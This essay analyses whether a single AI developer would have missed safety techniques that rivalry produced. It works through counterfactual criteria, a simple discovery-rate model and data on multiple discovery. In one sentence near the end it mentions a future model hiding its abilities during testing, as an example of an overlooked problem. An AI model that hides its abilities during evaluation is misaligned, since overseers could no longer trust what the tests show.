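# Judging Whether a Single AI Developer Would Have Missed a Safety Innovation

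## The question and how to state the comparison

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models and compete for customers, staff and money. Some AI governance plans would replace this competition with a single project, probably one that works closely with a government. One argument against such plans is that companies trying to outdo each other have found ways to make AI systems safer that a lone company would have missed.

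The claim that a single AI developer would have missed a safety innovation is counterfactual, meaning it is about what would have happened if one specified thing had been different. Nobody can rerun the past decade with one AI company in place of several. But for any single technique, we can specify the two worlds being compared, the period the comparison covers, and what evidence would change the answer.

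A safety innovation is any technique or practice meant to make AI systems safer, whether technical or institutional. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a technical one, in which people compare a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. A frontier safety policy is an institutional one, in which a company publishes the safeguards it must have in place if its models acquire certain dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is an example. The company issued the first version in September 2023, and version 3.4 took effect in July 2026.

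### The competing claims about rivalry

Anthropic hoped that its policy would start a "race to the top", in which other companies would adopt similar standards. In a post on version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) counted this among the things that had worked, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. GovAI's analysis of the same revision, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, confirms that Anthropic was the first company to publish such a policy. GovAI's researchers also worry that other companies will treat the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

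Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025) covers how competition could harm safety and how it could help. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) Competing projects each have a reason to build capabilities before the others do, and the pressure may be strong enough that they neglect safety, which is known as a race to the bottom. Forethought also lists ways competition could help. Companies may scrutinise their competitors' systems, publish technical safety work to look more responsible than their competitors, and build safer products, so far as customers want them and can tell the difference.

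That last condition matters a good deal because customers can see only some kinds of safety. They notice when a chatbot is rude, but they can't notice that a company skipped a test of whether its model helps with biological weapons, or that a model behaves badly only in rare situations. If competition rewards the safety that buyers can see, it may produce plenty of innovation of that kind and little of the kind they can't see, so the question has to be answered separately for each technique.

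Forethought calls the balance between the two races unclear. It adds that some racing could survive between teams inside a single project, and that governments could regulate rival projects, so the two worlds may differ less than they first seem to. Its tentative best guess is that centralising would be net bad because it would concentrate power. Forethought also says that having fewer projects could reduce innovation, which might slow a centralised American project, and that competition might increase innovation enough to outweigh the extra cost of running several projects. Neither point is specifically about safety techniques. Someone could therefore support or oppose a single project whatever they conclude about how much rivalry contributed to safety research.

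Sceptics of the claim about missed techniques argue that whichever company first sold a chatbot to the public would have adopted something like RLHF, even without competitors, because it would have had to stop the chatbot from insulting customers and helping them break the law. This argument is plausible for RLHF but much weaker for a frontier safety policy, which no customer demanded.

It also helps to separate effort from discovery. Most of Forethought's list is about effort, meaning that companies do more safety work, or show more of it, because others are watching. The claim about missed techniques is narrower and covers only ideas that would not have existed, or not in time. Rivalry could easily increase the effort companies put into known techniques without producing any new ones.

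### Three ways to lack a technique

Suppose a technique appeared in the real world in 2020 and the comparison runs through 2026. In the imagined world with a single developer, the technique counts as missed only if nobody has found it by the end of 2026. It does not count as missed if someone finds it late, say in 2024, or if the developer knows about it but does not use it.

People who argue about rivalry tend to treat these three outcomes as one, but each needs different evidence. For "never found", the useful evidence is whether anyone else was close to the same idea. For "found late", it is how long the delay would have been and what happened in the meantime. A four-year delay does little harm if the models of those years were too weak to be dangerous, but it may do a great deal if they were not. For "found but not used", the inventors hardly matter, and the useful evidence is about cost,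 who decides, and whether anyone outside could have made the developer act.

The comparison also depends on the cutoff date. A technique still missing at the end of 2026 may be found in 2027, so moving the date later can change a miss into a delay. Hardly anyone could defend, for any technique, the stronger claim that a lone developer would never have found it. Defenders of rivalry need only show a delay long enough to matter.

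RLHF took experiments, engineering and many hours of human judgement, so it is easy to picture a world in which nobody had yet made it work. A frontier safety policy needs no technical apparatus, and its basic idea, that a company should not release a model with a certain dangerous ability until it has a certain safeguard, could occur to anyone who has read about the licensing of nuclear plants. For policies, the more likely failure is that the idea is available but the developer sees no reason to bind itself publicly.

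### The choices that fix the comparison

Answering "Would a single developer have missed it?" first requires at least five decisions. Two people who make those decisions differently can disagree about the answer even if they agree on all the facts.

The comparison depends on which developer survives, because Google, OpenAI and a government laboratory have different managers, publishing habits and reasons to care about safety. It also matters whether the survivor is the company that invented the technique in the real world. If Anthropic is the survivor, for example, it plainly could have written a frontier safety policy, so the only question is whether it would have done so with no competitors to set an example for. The answer may well be different for a company that showed little interest until others had acted.

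The comparison also depends on where the rivals' staff would have worked. In 2021 a group of researchers left OpenAI and founded Anthropic. If nobody had been able to start a second company, some of them would presumably have stayed at OpenAI, and some might have gone to universities. A single developer that employed everyone who in fact worked for its rivals would have most of the people who produced the real techniques, under one management. If those people had gone into other lines of work, it would have only its own staff. Assuming the second case without saying so makes rivalry much easier to defend than it should be.

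Who else remains is a separate question. Outside researchers, meaning people at universities, nonprofits and public institutes who do not train frontier models, could stay as they are, and so could laboratories abroad. Forethought's question is only about western projects. Chinese developers carry on in its scenario, so the single western project could still get an idea from a foreign competitor. In a stricter version, only one organisation in the world trains frontier models. Even if outside researchers stay, many of them study models that companies release, and fewer companies release fewer models. Assuming that these researchers work as well as before is therefore a further choice, and it favours the single developer.

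The comparison also needs a start date, when the rivals drop out, and an end date. The start date determines how much of the rivals' work the single developer inherits, and the end date determines how much time it has to catch up. The developer has read all of its rivals' earlier papers if they vanish a month before the technique appeared, but none of them if they vanish ten years before.

Finally, whoever makes the comparison has to decide how broadly to describe the technique. The same problem arises in the history of science. Zhao's *Counterfactual History & The Minimal Rewrite Rule* discusses *Darwin Deleted* (2013), in which the historian Peter Bowler imagines the nineteenth and twentieth centuries without Charles Darwin. Bowler concludes that theories of evolution would have emerged anyway, but that natural selection would have played a much smaller part. So whether the world would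 have missed Darwin's idea depends on whether the idea is that species evolve or that natural selection drives the process.

The same thing happens with RLHF. If it is described as "using human judgements to train a model", it has many precursors, and almost any developer would have found it. If it is described as one particular algorithm, in which a second model learns to predict which outputs people prefer, it has fewer likely inventors. A sensible description names only the feature that makes the technique useful for safety. Evaluators should settle on the description before looking for other inventors, since it is tempting to widen it when they hope to find some and narrow it when they hope not to.

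### Changing as little history as possible

Political scientists and historians have argued for decades about how to tell a good counterfactual from a bad one. Tetlock and Belkin's *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996) offers six criteria. An argument should state clearly what changes and what is supposed to follow from it. The principles that link the two should be consistent with each other and with the change itself (cotenability). The change should alter as few well-established historical facts as possible (the minimal-rewrite rule). The linking principles should agree with established theory and statistics. They should also be projectable, meaning that they have testable implications elsewhere in the real world that hold up.

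All six criteria bear on the single-developer case, and *Squeezing Water out of Stones* (Virmajoki 2020) is a commentary that goes through them one by one. The clarity criterion is harder to meet than it seems, because what would have happened can depend on how the change came about. In Virmajoki's example, what would have been for breakfast without oatmeal depends on why there was none. If nobody had gone shopping, there would probably have been no bread either, but if the children had eaten the oatmeal, the bread would still have been there.

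Rivals can disappear in several ways too. A government might merge them, which would probably bring their staff into the single developer and perhaps impose secrecy rules that cut off outside researchers. Training might have become too expensive for more than one company. Or the founders of the other companies might never have raised any money, which would change the field from an earlier point, years before.

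Virmajoki advises removing the factor in question without considering how it would have come to be absent, because "had X been different" and "in the most likely circumstances in which X was different" are separate questions. For AI, both are worth asking, by different people. Someone judging how much credit rivalry deserves for a past technique needs the first. Someone deciding whether to merge the existing companies is asking about a particular merger, with its own rules about staff and secrecy, so the answer to the first question could mislead them badly.

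Cotenability matters once a route is specified. The standard example is the economic historian Robert Fogel's claim that without railroads the nineteenth-century American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly. One argument for this was that Americans would have invented the internal combustion engine sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that a theory of invention strong enough to imply that cars would have arrived fifty years earlier should also imply that railroads would have been invented. Virmajoki is unpersuaded, arguing that a surgical change leaves our theories as they are and needs no theory to explain it.

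Elster's objection still applies to a common argument in the AI debate, which attributes the absence of rivals to the enormous cost of training frontier models but claims that universities would have found the missing techniques. For any technique that needs experiments on large models, the cost that kept out a second company would have kept out the universities too. The argument holds only for techniques that researchers can develop on small models or on paper.

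The minimal-rewrite rule constrains the comparison the most. Virmajoki denies that it always holds, since a far-fetched change can still reveal a real cause, but accepts it for some purposes, because a small change keeps the world similar enough to ours for known cases to guide the judgement, and because showing that an event was contingent requires a small change. Removing every rival is a big change. Removing them from the start, with no DeepMind in 2010 and no OpenAI in 2015, would probably alter when language models became large, who worried about them, and whether anyone needed the technique at all.

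A more modest version keeps the real world as it was until shortly before the technique appeared, then stops every organisation but one from training frontier models. People, universities and published papers all stay. The single developer also keeps everything its rivals had found by then, which biases the comparison in its favour. Running the comparison from two start dates, one shortly before the technique appeared and one several years earlier, shows how much the answer depends on those findings.

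The rule also has a statistical basis. A scenario that requires five independent events, each with a 50% chance, happens about 3% of the time, so an argument is better when it depends on fewer guesses, whichever side it supports. Both sides make arguments that depend on several guesses. One side might argue that the lone developer would have hired the same researchers, who would have had the same idea, and that management would have backed it. The other might argue that without competitors, management would have cut the safety team and no outsider would have noticed the gap.

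For some effects of the change, we have to choose whether to let them occur or hold them fixed. Virmajoki's example is the western front in the First World War, where each offensive met a countermove and the lines hardly shifted. To explain the stalemate, we let the other side respond, but for another purpose we might hold its response fixed. There is no general rule for choosing, and either choice is acceptable if it is stated openly. In the AI case, the difficult effect is pace. A company with no competitors may train new models more slowly, so that in 2026 it has weaker models and less need of the technique. The lone developer then looks negligent if we compare the two worlds at the same date, but may not if we compare them at the same level of capability.

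Projectability is the criterion people most often skip. If developers without competitors stop looking for safety techniques, then earlier monopolies and closed state programmes should show something similar, which can be checked. Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *Predicting The Past* that historians rely on expert judgement all the time, yet few have considered making explicit predictions and testing them. Virmajoki cautions that a prediction always depends on auxiliary assumptions, so when one fails, an assumption may be wrong rather than the principle. A monopoly that invented plenty would count against the argument without settling it, because the monopoly may have had other reasons to invent.

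### Putting the comparison into numbers

A small model makes these choices explicit, because each must be expressed as a number. The possible finders of a technique fall into three groups: the developer that survives, its rivals, and outsiders (outside researchers and any foreign laboratories that remain). Each group has a discovery rate, which is roughly its chance per year of finding the technique if nobody has found it yet. The rates are d for the developer, r for the rivals and o for the outsiders.

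In a very short stretch of time, the chance that someone finds the technique is the sum of the rates multiplied by the length of the stretch. The chance that it stays hidden over a longer period is the product of the chances that it stays hidden in every short stretch. As the stretches shrink, the product approaches a simple formula:

chance that the technique is still missing after T years = exp(−(d + r + o) × T)

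The expected wait until someone finds the innovation is 1 / (d + r + o). In a world without rivals, r would be zero and the expected wait would be 1 / (d + o).

As an invented example, let d be 0.10, r be 0.30 and o be 0.20, which sum to 0.60. The chance that the technique is still undiscovered after two years is exp(−1.2), about 30%. Without the rivals, the sum falls to 0.30, that chance rises to exp(−0.6), about 55%, and the expected wait grows from 1.7 years to 3.3. The rivals account for half of the total rate in this example, but without them the technique still has a 45% chance of being discovered within two years.

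So far the model assumes that the developer takes up whatever outsiders find. If it instead ignores half of their findings, the useful part of the outside rate is 0.10 and the sum is 0.20. The chance that the developer still lacks the technique after two years is then 67%, and the expected wait is five years. The 67% combines two of the outcomes described earlier. In 55% of cases nobody has found the technique, and in the other 12% an outsider has found it but the developer has not used it. Getting the developer to take up more outside findings would reduce the 12%, while more research would do little to reduce it. Ignoring outside findings does less damage in the world with rivals, because another company may pick up an idea that one rejects.

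The choices from the previous sections change the numbers considerably. In the table, the rivals are three companies, each with a rate of 0.10.

| World | Developer | Rivals | Outsiders | Missing after 2 years | Missing after 5 years | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rivals present | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 30% | 5% | 1.7 years |
| One rival gone | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 37% | 8% | 2.0 years |
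| All rivals gone, half their rate moves to the developer with their staff | 0.25 | 0 | 0.20 | 41% | 11% | 2.2 years |
| All rivals gone | 0.10 | 0 | 0.20 | 55% | 22% | 3.3 years |
| All rivals gone, half of outside ideas ignored | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 67% | 37% | 5.0 years |
| All rivals and all outsiders gone | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 82% | 61% | 10.0 years |

The result depends heavily on the end date. With these rates, the gap between the worlds with and without rivals is 25 percentage points after two years, 17 after five and 5 after ten. The gap peaks at about 2.3 years, so a two-year comparison is close to the most favourable choice for a defender of rivalry. Someone who picks the end date after seeing the rates can make rivalry seem to matter a lot or very little.

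People argue about techniques that somebody did find, so the relevant probability is conditional on the technique having been found. In the example, the real world finds the technique within two years 70% of the time. In 25% of all cases, the real world has found it by then and the world without rivals has not. So if the technique did appear within two years, the chance that the single developer would still have lacked it at the end of them is 25 out of 70, or about 35%, not 55%.

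Knowing that a rival found the technique first changes the estimate again. Neither the developer nor any outsider had the technique on that day, so the single developer's world would have to wait another 3.3 years on average. A rival comes first in half of cases here, and half of 3.3 is 1.7, which equals the difference between the two expected waits. So the average delay is modest, but it combines many techniques that have no delay with some that have a long one.

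The model's simplifications bias its results in known directions. It assumes constant rates, but a problem often becomes visible only when AI models reach a certain ability, after which everybody works on it at once. It also assumes that how quickly one group finds a technique is independent of how quickly the others do. Some techniques are easy to find, so if several parties found one quickly, the single developer probably would have too, and the 35% would be too high. The rates are the weakest part of the model. For real techniques they have to be estimated, and the natural starting point is counts of how often scientists have independently made the same discovery.

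### One missing inventor and many missing rivals

Historians usually ask what would have happened to an invention without its inventor. Bowler asks this about Darwin, and his answer draws on everyone who was still there: the other naturalists, the breeders, the geologists. People tend to ask the same question about AI techniques out of habit, such as whether someone else would have come up with RLHF. Someone else very likely would have, but this is much weaker evidence than it seems that a single developer would have, because that person may have worked for another rival, and a single developer would have no rivals.

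In the table, removing one of three rivals raises the chance that the technique is missing after two years from 30% to 37%. Removing all three raises it to 55%. If the records show that two companies reached the same idea independently within a few months, that is good evidence that neither was indispensable. But it helps the case for the single developer only if one of the two is that developer. Otherwise the comparison removes both finders, leaving only weaker evidence that the idea was within reach at the time. An independent inventor at a university is much stronger evidence on this question than one at a competing laboratory, so it matters where a technique's other inventors worked as well as how many there were.

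In another respect, the vanished inventor is the harsher test, because it removes a person such as Darwin, whereas removing a company leaves its staff alive, educated and interested in the same problems. Some of them would have ended up at the surviving developer or in a university. The simple calculation sets the rivals' rate to zero, as if these people had never existed. The row in which half of that rate moves with the staff is probably closer to what most people mean by a single developer. Its figure of 41% is closer to the result for one missing rival than to the result when all the rivals disappear and their staff contribute nothing elsewhere.

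Removing only the inventor also leaves the same competitive pressure on everyone who remains. Removing all the rivals removes that pressure, so the developer's own rate may not stay at 0.10. It might fall, because the developer has no rivals to look more responsible than, or rise, because there is more time and money for research and a large organisation can set several teams on the same problem. With outsiders at 0.20, the developer's rate would have to reach 0.40, four times its original rate, for the world with a single developer to find the technique as quickly as the world with rivals did.

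## How often discoveries are made more than once

The obvious starting point for estimating a real technique's discovery rate is how often separate people have found the same thing. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published 148 examples in 1922. Familiar cases include calculus (Newton and Leibniz), natural selection (Darwin and Wallace) and the telephone, which Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray tried to patent on the same day. The sociologist Robert Merton drew on 264 cases in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961). The psychologist Dean Simonton later collected 1,434, which *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) describes as the result of a decade of manual searching.

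Merton called a discovery a multiple if two or more parties made it independently, and a singleton if only one did. He argued that multiples are the normal case and that singletons are the ones that need explaining. He thought most singletons would have become multiples, but once one scientist published, the others working on the problem read the paper and moved on.

Merton argued that discoveries are often made more than once partly because scientists care a great deal about being first, which would make little sense if they didn't expect somebody else to get there. The historian John Hedley Brooke counts this among Merton's more plausible arguments. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a blog post on Merton, also describes how other scientists repeated Henry Cavendish's unpublished findings, which they could not have learned from him. Merton still thought genius mattered, because one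 great scientist does what would otherwise take many lesser ones. In his view, losing that person delays a discovery but does not prevent it.

Almost nothing could count against Merton's thesis, because anyone can claim that a discovery made only once would have been made again if it hadn't been published. Merton himself called the thesis "apparently incorrigible" (quoted in Whitty, 2018, *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*).

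Two years later, in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) more carefully allowed that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that nobody has identified well. We know which scientists solved a problem but usually not how many others tried and failed, so we don't know how many people must work on a problem to make a solution likely. He warned that if funders cut the number of grants for a problem to one or very few, the discovery "may become anything but inevitable", at least for a while. Merton is the person most often associated with the view that discoveries are inevitable, but this warning is close to the worry about a single AI developer.

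He also thought duplicate discoveries were useful. Scientists often overlook a new result until someone finds it again, so each rediscovery makes the field more likely to adopt it. In AI, having fewer rivals could therefore increase both the number of techniques that nobody has found and the number that somebody has found but the developer does not use.

### Why lists cannot give a rate

To get a rate from a list of multiples, we would have to divide by the total number of discoveries that could have been listed. Simonton's 1,434 cases run from 1350 to 1990. Nearly half of the discoveries worth listing were multiples if those centuries produced 3,000 of them, but fewer than one in 200 were if they produced 300,000. Nobody knows the total. The compilers were also looking for multiples, and they were more likely to know about the famous ones.

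It is not always clear which discoveries belong on a list, either. Critics attacked Ogburn and Thomas for being imprecise about what makes two ideas the same, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist*. The same problem of how broadly to describe a technique arose with RLHF. A compiler who describes discoveries loosely can make a list considerably longer.

Some researchers have tried to get round the missing denominator with a model of chance. Suppose there is a stock of ideas, all equally easy to find, and a crowd of researchers who each have a small and independent chance of finding any one of them. The number of finders per idea then follows the Poisson distribution:

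chance that exactly k people find an idea = m^k × exp(−m) / k!

Here m is the average number of finders per idea, and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (0! is 1). If m is 1, there are as many finds as ideas. Out of 1,000 ideas, 368 then have no finder, 368 have one, 184 have two, 61 have three, and 19 have four or more. So 37% of ideas are never found, 37% are singletons and 26% are multiples.

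The rate of duplication depends on whether we count ideas or finders. Of the 632 ideas that somebody finds, 264 (42%) are found more than once. But only 368 of the 1,000 finds are of ideas that nobody else found, so 63% of finders share their discovery with someone else. A survey of scientists would therefore show more duplication than a survey of ideas, even though both cover the same discoveries.

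In the same model, if half of the seekers disappear, m falls to 0.5 and the share of ideas that nobody finds rises from 37% to 61%. The remaining half would have a 38% chance of missing any given idea that the full community found, even though multiples are common.

A list of multiples contains only the ideas with two or more finders, so modellers estimate m from the relative numbers of doubles, triples and quadruples. If m is 1, there should be three doubles for every triple and four triples for every quadruple. Modellers then use m to estimate how many ideas had one finder and how many had none, which are the numbers that matter here. The sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner argued in 1983 that the historical lists better fit a model in which each discovery lowers the chance of another, because news of it spreads. Models that include communication, or that let the stock of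 ideas run out, can produce the same pattern of doubles and triples while giving different estimates of how many ideas nobody finds, so even a perfect fit to the lists would not settle that number.

### Multiples in citation data

Li and colleagues tried to replace the handmade lists with citations from more than 40 million journal articles. They used the disruption index, which sorts later papers into three groups: those that cite the paper in question but none of its references, those that cite both, and those that cite the references but not the paper. The score is the size of the first group minus the second, divided by the total of all three, so it runs from −1 to 1. A high score means that later researchers cite the new paper in place of what came before it. Citations to a paper's references are heavily concentrated on the most cited one, so Li and colleagues read a high score as a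 sign that the paper has displaced that reference.

The researchers then took 12,564 papers that had at least 100 citations and a score above 0.2, grouped those that had displaced the same reference, and counted each group as a multiple discovery. Most groups were small, but a few were far larger than the Poisson model allows. The same long tail appeared in Merton's list, Simonton's list, and a set of 880 multiples from a database of protein structures. Li and colleagues conclude that Merton had the mathematics wrong but was right that breakthroughs are inevitable.

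This conclusion depends on whether papers that displace the same reference contain the same discovery. The main evidence is that a high-scoring paper and its top reference share a field label 62% of the time, compared with 1.5% for random pairs. But there are only 292 labels, and two papers can share one as broad as "Molecular Biology" without having much else in common.

Li and colleagues' own examples are mixed. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church made a real multiple discovery in 1936, when both built on Kurt Gödel's work and independently showed that no general procedure can decide whether a mathematical statement is provable. Li and colleagues also count the double helix, because James Watson and Francis Crick on one side, and Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling on the other, displaced Linus Pauling's mistaken triple helix. But Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's X-ray results before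 they finished their model, so the two pairs did not work independently. The top reference in John Nash's 1951 paper on games is the book that founded game theory. Lloyd Shapley's 1953 rule for dividing a coalition's gains also builds on that book, but it is not a rediscovery of Nash's equilibrium.

The method can also miss real multiples. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2025) examines the J/ψ particle, which two teams announced on the same day in November 1974. The two papers cite each other, so later papers that cite both seem to be relying on an older reference. These mutual citations lower the papers' scores from 0.085 and 0.80 to −0.11 and −0.64. Peter Higgs's 1964 paper on why particles have mass drops from 0.28 to −0.27 for the same reason. A filter that keeps only scores above 0.2 would therefore exclude both the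 Higgs paper and the J/ψ paper that would otherwise have scored 0.80.

Kim and colleagues built a different measure, which places two papers close together when later research uses them in similar ways. In 332,518 physics papers, it found 18,417 pairs from the same year that might be simultaneous discoveries. They checked the 80 papers with more than 300 citations and classed 64 as simultaneous. But in 30 of these, the same authors had spread one finding over several papers. Only the other 34 were independent, so using 64 as the number of discoveries with a backup inventor would nearly double the correct count.

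The long tail probably survives these problems, since it also appears in the handmade lists, but it does not show that discoveries are inevitable. We would expect a long tail if ideas differ greatly in how many people look for them, and for the same total number of finds, those differences leave more ideas with no finder. Suppose one idea in ten attracts 5.5 finders on average and the other nine attract 0.5 each. The overall average is 1, but nobody finds 55% of the ideas, compared with 37% if every idea attracted one finder on average. The group sizes also do not show that most breakthroughs were made more than once. Li and colleagues report 624 multiples in their citation data, compared with 12,564 candidate papers, so most candidates have no match unless the average group has more than ten members.

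### Counts over whole populations

A better approach is to start from a complete set of discoveries or researchers and ask how many had a rival. Matt Clancy's newsletter article *How common is independent discovery?* reviews five such attempts.

The sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academic mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists in 1966. Of these, 63% said they had been beaten to a result at least once in their careers, but only 1.2% said that someone had already anticipated their current project. If people are on average halfway through a project when surveyed, the chance of being anticipated over a whole project is roughly double that, or about 2.5%. The 63% is much higher because a career contains many projects, and only the 2.5% bears on whether rivals are redundant.

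Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein had unusually good data from structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. These researchers normally deposit a finished structure in a shared database, which keeps it confidential until publication. Hill and Stein could therefore see when two teams had worked on the same protein without knowing each other's results. This happened for 2.9% of proteins between 1999 and 2017, under a fairly loose standard that counts closely related proteins as the same.

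Deryc Painter and colleagues looked for technical terms that first appeared in papers on evolutionary medicine between 2007 and 2011. Most were for concepts borrowed from other fields. Of the 3,488 new terms that later papers used again, 197 (5.6%) came from more than one paper in the same year. Some of those papers share an author, so the rate of independent introduction is lower, and Clancy thinks 2–3% is plausible.

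When scientists credit two teams with the same discovery, they tend to cite both papers side by side in one bracket. Michaël Bikard searched the medical database PubMed for pairs of papers often cited this way and found 10,927. In his account of the method in INSEAD Knowledge, he leaves the threshold of similarity to whoever uses the data. PubMed holds 29.3 million papers, which works out to one pair for every 2,700 papers, but most of them could not have qualified. Each paper in a pair needs at least five citations, and the database must hold the full text of at least three papers that cite both. If a fifth of the papers qualified, the number of pairs would be about 0.2% of the number of qualifying papers. It would be 3% only if about one paper in eighty qualified.

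The lowest figure comes from American patents. Until 2013 the patent office gave priority to the first person to invent, and when two parties claimed the same invention, it opened an interference proceeding to decide who had invented it first. There were 1,329 interference decisions between 1998 and 2014, equal to 0.02% of the about 6.3 million successful applications from the matching years.

| Study | Population | Share with another finder | Main weakness |
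|---|---|---|---|
| Hagstrom | 1,947 scientists, 1966 | about 2.5% per project | Relies on memory and on the halfway assumption |
| Hill and Stein | Protein structures, 1999–2017 | 2.9% | Counts related proteins as the same |
| Painter and colleagues | 3,488 new terms, 2007–2011 | 5.6%, probably nearer 2–3% | Includes repeat papers by one author |
| Bikard | 29.3 million medical papers | about 0.04% of all papers | Most papers cannot qualify |
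| Patent interferences | 6.3 million US patents | 0.02% | Only formal disputes count |

The academic figures agree better than we might expect from such different methods. The patent figure is more than a hundred times lower, but I would not treat it as a measure of how often inventors duplicate each other. An inventor who learns of a competing patent before applying will probably drop the idea, and inventors whose work overlaps don't have to start a dispute.

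Clancy also tries a broader measure for patents. Examiners used about 14% of a large sample of patents to reject later applicants' claims as not new. On his most generous assumptions, a little over half of these rejections were serious enough to block the application. That implies at most 8% of patents were reinvented over a decade, or 0.8% a year. He puts little weight on this estimate because some of the rejected applicants had probably copied an existing invention and hoped to get it past the examiner, while other people who could have reinvented it never applied.

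These counts also cast doubt on the Poisson model with an average of one finder per idea. Under that model, 42% of found ideas would be multiples, but Hill and Stein found 2.9%. Matching 2.9% would require an average of about 0.06 finders per idea, which would leave 94% of the ideas within reach unfound. The 94% is not a literal estimate, because it assumes that all ideas are equally easy to find and ignores anyone who would have found an idea later. But it shows how much the results depend on whether we begin from famous cases or ordinary ones.

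### From a yearly rate to the chance that nobody finds it

Simultaneous discoveries are rarer than discoveries that another team would eventually have made. We want to know whether someone else would have found an idea within some period if its finder had never existed. We can rarely observe this, because anyone able to rediscover a published idea will usually read about it first. Clancy therefore estimates it from simultaneous discoveries.

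Suppose a project takes a year, and the chance that someone else publishes the same result during that year is 2–3%. Suppose also that the first researcher drops the project and the yearly chance stays the same. Multiplying the yearly chances that nobody publishes the result, as in the earlier model, gives a 54–67% chance that it is still missing after twenty years. If the project takes two years, the 2–3% is spread over both years, and the chance that the result is still missing rises to 74–82%. At 0.1% a year, which is closer to the patent and PubMed figures, it is 98%.

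At 10% a year the chance falls to 12%. Clancy assumed the 10% rate to show what would follow if several times as many people pursued important ideas as ordinary ones, but people sometimes quote it as the measured rate for important discoveries. The 2–3% rate comes from data, but extending it to twenty years is an extrapolation.

He names two weak points in the calculation. The yearly chance may not stay constant, because growing knowledge can make an idea easier to see, while a change of fashion can draw attention away from it. The chance also differs between ideas. If a fifth of them have an 11% yearly chance and the rest have 1%, the average is still 3%, but 67% are missing after twenty years, compared with 54% if every idea has a 3% chance.

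However, a team's chance of being beaten to a discovery understates the chance that others would have made it if the team had not existed. Scientists avoid problems that they know a strong team is already working on, and some of them would have taken up the problem in that team's absence. The effect is probably small for obscure topics, where nobody was watching the team, but it could be large in AI, where researchers know roughly what the leading laboratories are doing.

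### Important ideas attract more seekers

Most scientific papers matter very little, so an average over all of them is a poor guide to the important ones. The best evidence that important ideas are different also comes from research on proteins. In a second study, Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each protein structure would earn, using only what scientists could have known before they started, such as whether the protein occurs in humans and how much earlier work there was on it. Proteins with higher predicted citations drew many more groups. The most popular cluster of proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median cluster.

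Other studies that Clancy reviews found similar patterns. Proteins that two teams solved received 26 citations over the next five years, compared with 17 for the rest. In Hagstrom's survey, more-cited scientists were more likely to say that someone had beaten them to a result. More valuable patents, judged by citations, renewal fees and lawsuits, more often block a later application. The patent evidence is weak for the reasons already given, and the difference in protein citations may partly reflect popular topics attracting both more teams and more readers.

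We can roughly estimate the yearly chance of rediscovery from the number of seekers. If each has the same independent chance, four times the usual number raises a 2.5% yearly chance to 1 − 0.975^4, or about 10%, so Clancy's 10% corresponds to an idea with four times the usual number of seekers. Fifty times the usual number would give 72%. That is too high for most purposes, because many of those groups would be working on slightly different versions, but it shows how quickly the most popular ideas stop depending on any one finder.

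Multiple discovery is more likely when an idea looks important in advance. Clancy thinks the most fragile ideas are those that turn out to be important but did not look it beforehand, because few people are working on them and one researcher giving up can delay the discovery for a long time. This is a serious problem when applying the evidence to AI safety. RLHF is now widely considered important, but its estimated rate of multiple discovery should depend on how important it looked to researchers before it worked.

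### Choosing a starting range

For an AI safety technique, 2–3% a year is a sensible figure to begin from, and four features of the case should move it.

The first is crowding, or how many people were already working on the problem. Papers from the years before the discovery are a better guide than memories, since people who later worked on a successful technique tend to remember being interested in it earlier than they were. Only people able to do the work should count. Whitty suggests that simultaneous discovery becomes less likely when a proof needs "big machinery", his term for advanced theory that only a small and well-coordinated group can use. His example is a 1998 proof of a conjecture about colouring graphs, for which he thinks a second, simultaneous proof was very unlikely. The equivalent in AI is a technique that researchers can test only on the largest models, since hundreds of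 people may be interested in the problem while only a few dozen have the means to solve it.

Visible importance is a related but separate factor, because a problem can look important before many people work on it. Anyone can see that a model insulting users is a problem. The possibility that a future model will hide its abilities during testing looked speculative for years, so fewer people would have taken it up.

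Commercial value should make duplicate discoveries more common when a technique also improves a product. But companies often keep valuable methods secret. Secrecy prevents Merton's forestalled multiples, because researchers don't give up a problem over a discovery they haven't heard about. It also hides duplicates, so the number of known inventors of a commercially valuable technique may be too low.

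Finally, the speed of the field matters. Hagstrom's 2.5% is a chance per project, and Clancy's calculation converts it to a yearly figure by assuming that a project takes a year. If a typical machine learning project takes three months, the same chance per project comes to about 10% a year. The graph theorist Frank Harary, quoted by Whitty, thought independent discovery was probably the rule in a field growing as fast as his own. He was reminiscing about a dozen or so cases, so this is only a hint that fast fields are different.

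The table applies the conversion to periods more relevant to AI than twenty years.

| Chance per year that someone else finds it | Missing after 2 years | Missing after 5 years | Missing after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 95% | 82% |
| 3% | 94% | 86% | 54% |
| 10% | 81% | 59% | 12% |
| 30% | 49% | 17% | under 1% |

I would start at an annual chance of 1–5% for a technique that few people were looking for and that had no obvious commercial use, 5–15% for one that was visibly important but expensive to test or of little interest to customers, and 15–40% for one that many groups wanted and that would improve a product. These ranges are judgements, and nobody has measured them. The highest range is roughly what would result from four times the usual number of people searching at four times the usual speed, which raises a 2.5% chance to 33%. The invented rates in the earlier example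 added up to 0.60, or a 45% chance each year, so that example described an unusually crowded problem.

The answer also depends on the end date. If an idea has a 10% chance of being discovered each year, it is very likely to be found within twenty years, but it will probably still be missing after two.

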